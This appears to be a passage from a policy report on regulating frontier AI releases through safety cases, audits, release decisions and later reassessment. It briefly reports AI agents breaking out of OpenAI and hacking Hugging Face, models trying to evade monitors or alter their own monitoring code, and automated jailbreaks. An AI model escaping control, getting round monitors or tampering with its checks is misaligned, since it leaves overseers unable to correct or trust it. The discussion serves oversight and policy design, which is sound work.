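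The British government has considered this problem in the AI assurance market, which covers ordinary business systems as well as frontier models. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, estimates that 524 companies worked in this market in 2024. It calls the quality of their services unclear and cites research suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

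The roadmap compares three ways the government could raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods, or accrediting whole firms. It favours starting with individuals. Certifying a method now might imply that experts agree on it when they do not, and would make it harder to change as knowledge improves. It can also be slow and expensive. Certification under an established cybersecurity scheme takes six months to a year on average, and many companies have opted out because of the cost. Accrediting firms is difficult because their services vary so much and few standards exist to judge them by.

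The government did not want to create a regulated profession immediately either, because it first had to establish which skills the work requires. It planned a consortium to prepare for one, and the consortium's first-year tasks include a code of ethics and a skills framework, according to BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads that part of the work. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

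This order makes sense for improving auditors' skills. A certificate in an outdated test would be worse than none, while someone who understands models and statistics can learn a new test. But none of the three options changes who chooses or pays the auditor. Gujarat already required its auditors to have the right degrees, and their reports improved because their incentives changed. Britain could start on both problems now by requiring independent selection of auditors for frontier audits while the consortium works out what a qualified auditor needs to know.

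### Liability for a bad audit

Making auditors pay for negligence would encourage them to be careful, but a group that earned $2.6 million from an audit could not compensate the victims of a disaster costing billions. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who face negligence claims may refuse to examine the most dangerous models, which most need auditing. Full immunity would also be a mistake, because a careless auditor would risk only its reputation.

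One compromise is to cap an auditor's liability for honest mistakes at a few times its fee, with no cap for fraud or deliberate concealment. The developer should remain fully liable; otherwise it could use the audit to pass its responsibility to an organisation that cannot pay. The lead auditor should sign the report by name. Signing costs almost nothing, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that it has improved results in financial auditing.

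### Reports and repeat checks

Publishing an audit lets other experts find mistakes and makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result. But a full report could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and developers might withhold more from an auditor if they expect every problem to be made public. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. METR has done something similar by reading an unredacted document and commenting publicly on whether the developer's redactions were reasonable.

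In a safety-case regime, the regulator should always get the full report directly from the auditor, at the same time as the company. Otherwise the company could ask for changes before officials saw it. An auditor should have to tell the regulator immediately about a serious danger, a false statement in the safety case or a refusal to provide evidence. An auditor who resigns should have to explain why.

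The main objection to such a duty is that staff may tell auditors less for fear of being reported. A narrow duty with published criteria would reduce that fear, since most mistakes would stay between the company and the auditor until the final report. After the 737 MAX crashes, it is hard to defend letting auditors withhold serious dangers they know about from the regulator.

The government should also repeat some of the auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. How it chooses which tests to repeat greatly affects its chance of catching false results. Suppose an audit contains 50 test results and the auditor has falsified five. If the government repeats every result in one audit out of five, chosen at random, it has a 20 per cent chance of picking this audit. Repeating ten random results from every audit takes about the same amount of work, but gives it a 69 per cent chance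 of checking at least one of the false results.

If the auditor falsified only one result, the chance would be 20 per cent either way. The government should therefore always repeat the results that matter most to the release decision and pick the others at random, without telling the auditor in advance which ones. A mismatch would not prove dishonesty, because the government's team might have made the mistake or been better at eliciting the model's abilities. Paying a bonus for accuracy could discourage auditors from reporting a dangerous ability that the government's testers might miss. Such bonuses would be safer if limited to tests that any competent team can reproduce, such as whether a particular attack gets past the safeguards.

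### The dispute over effective altruism

The dispute in Washington over auditors' independence now extends to their beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading AI companies.

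Critics cite METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Critics also point out that an Anthropic employee left the company to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

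The two complaints concern opposite biases. Someone with a personal tie to OpenAI might be too lenient with the company, while someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might be too quick to predict one. These biases need different remedies. Auditors should disclose close family ties and financial interests, and the regulator could apply the same recusal rules to them as to its own reviewers. The timing of Christiano's appointment addresses part of the criticism, but a rule should also cover appointments being discussed during an investigation.

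Excluding people for their beliefs would be much harder to justify. Concern about catastrophic risk is a common reason for learning to test for it, so banning people who hold that concern would remove many of the most experienced evaluators. It would also give the government a way to reject auditors whose findings it disliked. But the critics are right that auditors who share beliefs can make the same mistakes. Auditors who all come from the same circle may neglect the same risks or interpret an ambiguous result in the same way.

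The proposed alternatives also have conflicts of interest. Contractors such as Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients and may want more of that business. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find flaws, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and could learn trade secrets.

A regulator could use the disagreement by giving the same evidence to two auditors from different backgrounds, such as METR and a defence contractor, and asking each to write its conclusions before seeing the other's. Agreement between them would be harder to dismiss as the product of one group's beliefs. If they disagreed, the regulator could ask them which test or assumption caused the difference and have its own staff check it.

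## Deciding on a release and reopening the decision

After the review, the tests and the audit, an official has to decide whether the developer may release the model. The evidence will rarely be complete, and the people who examined it may disagree. The official also has to decide fairly quickly, because the developer loses money with every week of delay and other companies' models keep improving.

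### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The argument meets the risk threshold for everything the developer plans | Release the named version for the stated use |
| Accept with conditions | The argument holds for a narrower use, or with an extra safeguard | Release within those limits |
| Ask for more | Specific evidence could settle the open doubts | Keep testing, but not release |
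| Refuse | The risk is too high, or the developer cannot answer an important doubt | Change the model or its safeguards and submit a new case |
| Withdraw | Later evidence undermines an accepted case | Restrict or shut down the model already in use |

Each condition on a release should address a doubt raised in the review, and officials should be able to check whether the developer is meeting it. A requirement to "monitor responsibly" addresses no specific doubt and can't be checked. If reviewers doubt that the monitoring catches patient attackers, the regulator could limit the release to 10,000 verified customers for three months and require the developer to report what share of planted attacks its monitors caught. The permission should lapse after three months unless the regulator renews it. Otherwise a trial release could become permanent because nobody reviewed it.

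Either side can misuse a request for more evidence. A regulator that is afraid to refuse can keep asking questions, which blocks the model without giving the developer a decision to appeal. A developer can send partial answers and hope officials get tired. The regulator would limit both problems by listing every question at once and allowing two rounds of answers before it decides.

Such requests can still save lives. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed the drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects.

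In a safety-case regime the developer has the burden of proof, but the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would have put it on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates objected and Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

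The main problem is the word "imminent". A 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, but a court might well decide that the pandemic was not imminent. Still, a government should not take a product off the market on suspicion alone. A law could require imminent danger for emergency withdrawals, in which officials act before hearing the developer, and apply the ordinary safety-case standard to first releases.

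Hospitals and banks may depend on a model by the time a regulator wants to withdraw it, so the developer should keep an earlier accepted version ready to take over. The regulator can also act in stages. It can first stop new sign-ups, then turn off the dangerous function, then limit the model to vetted users, and shut it down only if those steps are not enough.

### When the experts disagree

A developer might report that its model failed a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. An auditor might also get 50 failures in 50 attempts, while the government evaluator gets 2 successes in 20. If the model's true success rate were 10 per cent in every set-up, 50 failures in 50 attempts would happen only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the testers probably ran their tests differently.

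One evaluator's two successes show that the model can do the task, even though the other two evaluators could not get it to in 100 attempts. The regulator should therefore not side with the majority. It should check that all three tested the same version, then have the successful evaluator give its set-up to the others and ask them to repeat the test.

Repeating a test will not settle a dispute about what the results mean, such as the one between AISI and Anthropic over why newer Claude models behaved better in simulations. The regulator can instead look for a decision that would be acceptable whichever side is right, such as allowing only uses in which a person approves each action. It can also ask the two sides to agree in advance on an experiment for which they predict different results.

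Sometimes the experts agree on the facts and disagree only about whether the remaining doubt is tolerable. The responsible official then has to decide, and should publish the strongest dissent alongside her reasons.

### Signatures, publication and appeals

A senior executive should sign a statement that the safety case is complete and that the company has withheld no relevant result. The head of the government evaluator should sign its findings, as the lead auditor signs the audit. At the regulator, a named official who did not lead the review should sign the decision and confirm that she has read the case. Requiring that confirmation would have been useful for the Nimrod safety case. If the law lets a minister overrule her, the minister should have to sign a separate decision with separate reasons.

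On the day of the decision, the regulator should state publicly exactly which version the decision covers, the permitted uses, the conditions and the main reasons. It should hold back working attack methods, secret intelligence and genuine trade secrets, but say what kind of material it has left out.

A developer should be able to appeal to a tribunal that includes technical members. Reasonable grounds would be that officials got a fact wrong, ignored evidence, broke their own procedure or imposed a condition out of proportion to the doubt that prompted it. New test results should go back to the regulator instead, because the tribunal would not have the staff to assess them. A refusal should stay in force during the appeal, but the tribunal would have to rule within about a month, because after six months the model would be obsolete and winning would help the developer little.

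If only developers can appeal, the tribunal will correct decisions that are too strict and never those that are too lenient. The law could let the government evaluator, or an advocate appointed to represent the public, appeal against an approval.

### The cost of each mistake

Approving a dangerous model could kill people, but delaying a safe one also does harm, for instance if researchers find a treatment later or companies take longer to fix security flaws. The harm from delay is harder to see because, while an inquiry may name the official who approved a disastrous model, nobody can identify the patient who would have lived if the official had approved a safe one sooner. Critics have long argued that this makes drug regulators too cautious. An AI regulator may face the opposite pressure if ministers want their country's companies to stay ahead.

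More testing is worth the delay if q × D is greater than B × t, where q is the chance that the testing prevents a disaster, D is the harm the disaster would do, B is the monthly benefit of the new model over those already available, and t is the delay in months. If, for illustration, the benefit were $2 billion a month and the delay two months, waiting would cost $4 billion. If the government values preventing a death at $10 million, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would cost $10 billion, and the testing would need a 40 per cent chance of preventing it. For a disaster that killed a million people, a chance of 1 in 2,500 would be enough.

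A long delay is easiest to justify when the possible disaster is very large or the new model adds little to what people already have. The second condition is common when developers release a new model every few months, because customers can keep using the previous one. But a regulator that held back a much better model for months over a small danger would probably do more harm than good.

People disagree about whether a model's benefits should affect the release decision at all. Those who want to count them point out that medicines regulators approve drugs with serious side effects if the drugs help patients enough. A model that finds security flaws may also help defenders more than attackers, and a rule that ignored this could leave the public less safe.

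The opposing argument is that a patient gets both the benefit and the risk of a drug and can refuse it, while most people whom an AI catastrophe would kill would never have had that choice. Benefits are also easy to promise. A developer can predict cures for many diseases, and a minister can say that the country must win a race. If such claims can outweigh any risk, the threshold no longer limits risk.

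Under British nuclear law, a minister decides whether the benefits of a type of reactor outweigh the harm its radiation does to health, and the safety regulator separately judges whether a particular plant is safe. AI could be regulated similarly, with a risk threshold that the regulator could not raise just because a model was useful. Below the threshold, a model's benefits could affect the conditions of its release, so that hospitals might get access before the general public. A government that wanted to accept more risk would have to raise the threshold openly.

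### What should reopen a decision

An accepted safety case covers only one version of a model in a stated use, so the regulator should agree with the developer in advance which changes require a new assessment. These would usually include retraining, new tools, longer unsupervised runs and access for a new group of users.

Updates that each look immaterial can add up to a material change. If each one raises a model's score on a biology test by 3 per cent, ten of them raise it by 34 per cent. The developer should therefore compare each update with the version that the regulator last assessed, not just with the previous one.

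A model can also become more dangerous without changing, because someone may find a new way of eliciting its abilities, such as better scaffolding, and get it to do a task it failed during the review. Such a discovery could affect several developers at once. For instance, when AISI announced its automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, it gave regulators a reason to doubt every safety case that relied on refusals. A regulator could keep a register of the main assumptions behind each accepted case, so that it could tell within hours which cases to check.

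An incident can reopen a decision even if nobody was hurt. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch 99.9 per cent of a model's attempts to get around its restrictions, and one of the first 100 attempts succeeds. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 10 per cent if the claim is true, and 63 per cent if the monitors catch only 99 per cent. The incident therefore makes the lower figure much more plausible, though it doesn't prove the claim false.

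Safeguards can also weaken without any dramatic event. The company might cut the team that reads the monitors' alerts, or raise the threshold for sending an alert to a person because of too many false alarms. Theft of the weights would defeat most safeguards at once.

Because a full reassessment takes time, the regulator should first decide, within a day or so, whether the model can stay in use during the review, needs temporary limits, or must be taken out of use.

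### Safety cases that update continuously

In most industries, revising a safety case is slow manual work. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes software to help developers create a safety case and partly automate its revision when the model, its surroundings or knowledge of the risks changes. The proposal adapts two methods from self-driving cars. Developers would write the argument in a form that a computer can check for consistency with the current system, and they would attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to individual claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim may no longer hold.

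Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a template for hacking risks. A developer using it might claim that non-experts with its model perform worse than apprentices. The developer could rerun the hacking exercises each month with the newest publicly available scaffolding. If the score rose above the apprentices' level, the software would mark the claim and every conclusion that depended on it as doubtful, and alert the people responsible.

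This would shorten the time between a change and its discovery, and reviewers could see which part of the argument to re-examine. But indicators track only doubts that someone has already thought of. If the original case left out a way of causing harm, the software could show no problem for months. Cârlan and colleagues accept that getting the initial argument right is still most important, especially for the most severe risks.

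Continuous updates may also leave the regulator unsure what it approved. It should keep a fixed copy of the accepted case and a log of every later change, and receive the indicators directly. The developer should need the regulator's consent to change any threshold, because it would otherwise be tempted to respond to an awkward alert by moving the threshold instead of fixing the model.

### Publishing a model's weights

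All these ways of correcting a decision stop working once anyone can download the model's weights.

A model can add much more risk if its developer can't withdraw it. If a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a catastrophe and the developer withdraws it after two months, it has added about 1 in 60,000 in total. If people keep using downloaded copies for five years, the total is about 1 in 2,000, or 30 times as much. The annual risk from these copies would probably be higher too, because users can remove the safeguards, though it might fall later if defences improved.

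The developer should therefore have to show that the model would be safe without safeguards, even if skilled people retrained it and used better scaffolding than exists today. This normally requires an inability argument with a wide margin, since a control argument fails once the weights are public.

Open weights let researchers study the model, let companies keep their data on their own computers, and mean that nobody has to depend on a single supplier. A developer could keep most of the ordinary commercial benefits, and temporarily give up some of the research benefits, by offering the model through its own service first. Moonshot AI planned to wait 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights. Waiting several months would give outsiders time to find abilities that the first tests had missed, while the developer could still address them.

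### Why public release is too late

While a developer uses a new model only internally, the model may write the company's code, run experiments and have access to its most sensitive systems. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

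Things can go wrong well before release, as they did in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents began to break out within OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, but the company disclosed the problem only at the end of July. The three are outspoken opponents of building superhuman AI, but if their chronology is right, a regulator that waited for an application to release the model would have missed about two months of warning signs.

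The regulator should make a separate decision before a developer gives a model broad internal access. The safety case would focus less on malicious customers than one for public release, and more on theft, sabotage by the model and mistakes in its permissions. The developer would have to show, for example, that the model could not change the code of its own monitors and that staff could stop every running copy within minutes.

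Developers produce many experimental versions, so approving each one would be impractical. The regulator could approve a set of limits instead, such as a maximum level of ability, certain permissions and no internet access. The developer could use any version within those limits without asking again.

### When reviews are slower than progress

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

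AISI has seen a similar acceleration in hacking. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

If ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months.

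| Time that passes | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 4.8 times | 12 times | 32 times |

Some of the assumptions behind a regulator's decision may be out of date by the time the regulator publishes it. At METR's rate, the time horizons of new models more than double during a four-month review, though this does not mean that the risk doubles. While the model under review stays the same, the developer may already be using a stronger successor internally, and attackers may have better tools to combine with the model.

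Reviewers can save time by starting while the model is still being trained. They could settle the list of risks, the structure of the argument and the choice of tests before training ends, leaving only the final results for the last few weeks. If they still could not keep up, the regulator would have to limit submissions.

New laws take longer than reviews. Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force. If METR's trend continued for that long, a 27-hour time horizon would grow 32-fold to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that some people expect AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own as soon as next summer. They still think it is premature to give up on policy, and point to California's proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside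 AI companies.

Hashim and colleagues note that the SAFE draft would almost immediately give the commerce secretary the power to order emergency halts. For more than a year after that, the government could stop a model but would lack the routine evidence to know when it should. Congress could fix much of this by making the simplest duties take effect within a month or two. Developers could hand over their existing test results and incident records without a new agency or new standards.

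### When no argument is good enough

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the limits of current safety methods. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that these methods have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems. They believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this.

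Their warning applies to every argument a developer can still make when its model is too capable for an inability argument. Control arguments depend on monitoring, which they expect may weaken as AI systems take over more of AI development. For trustworthiness arguments, they know of no method that ensures a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

Deference arguments, which rely on one AI model's judgement that another is safe, also look weak. Faisal describes an AISI evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51 per cent when it could also read the written reasoning. A regulator should be very reluctant to rely on such a model's assessment of another.

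A developer has not made its case if it lacks evidence that its safety methods will work, even though this lack of evidence does not show that they will fail. The government then has three main options.

The government can refuse the release. This follows directly from the rules and gives every developer a strong reason to invest in safety research. But if the refusal covers only public release, the company can keep using the model to build a more powerful one, and outsiders will learn less about what it can do. A refusal on these grounds should therefore also cover broad internal use.

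A government can limit a model's use until the developer has a better argument that it is safe. A developer might be unable to show that a model is safe with internet access and thousands of copies running, but able to show that it is safe on an isolated computer where people check everything it produces. Researchers could then study the model and perhaps find better safety methods. The developer still needs a safety case for this restricted use, but the case makes a narrower claim. The limits also have to stay in place under commercial pressure, since each small relaxation may look harmless on its own.

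Or the government can slow development to give safety research time to catch up. Besides limiting the growth of abilities, the SAFE draft would let the government require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes September calls for a slowdown by the chief executives of frontier companies. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) calls for immediate limits on using AI to improve itself.

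If a slowdown stretched the doubling time from 3.6 months to a year, growth over 18 months would fall from 32-fold to less than threefold. The slowdown would be of little use unless safety research continued at full speed and governments said in advance what evidence would allow faster development again. It would also be difficult to enforce, because officials would have to monitor training and research as well as finished products.

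A country that acts alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. None is a limit on the speed of development. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and these could specify what governments should do with a model that nobody can show to be safe.

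Some governments will want to allow the release of a system whose safety case has failed, arguing that a hostile state is about to build something worse. In a real emergency, that could be the right choice. But it would be a political decision to accept a risk above the threshold, and the regulator should not disguise it by finding the safety case adequate. The regulator should record that the case failed and leave the minister to overrule that finding in the minister's own name, for a fixed period and with reasons that the legislature can challenge.
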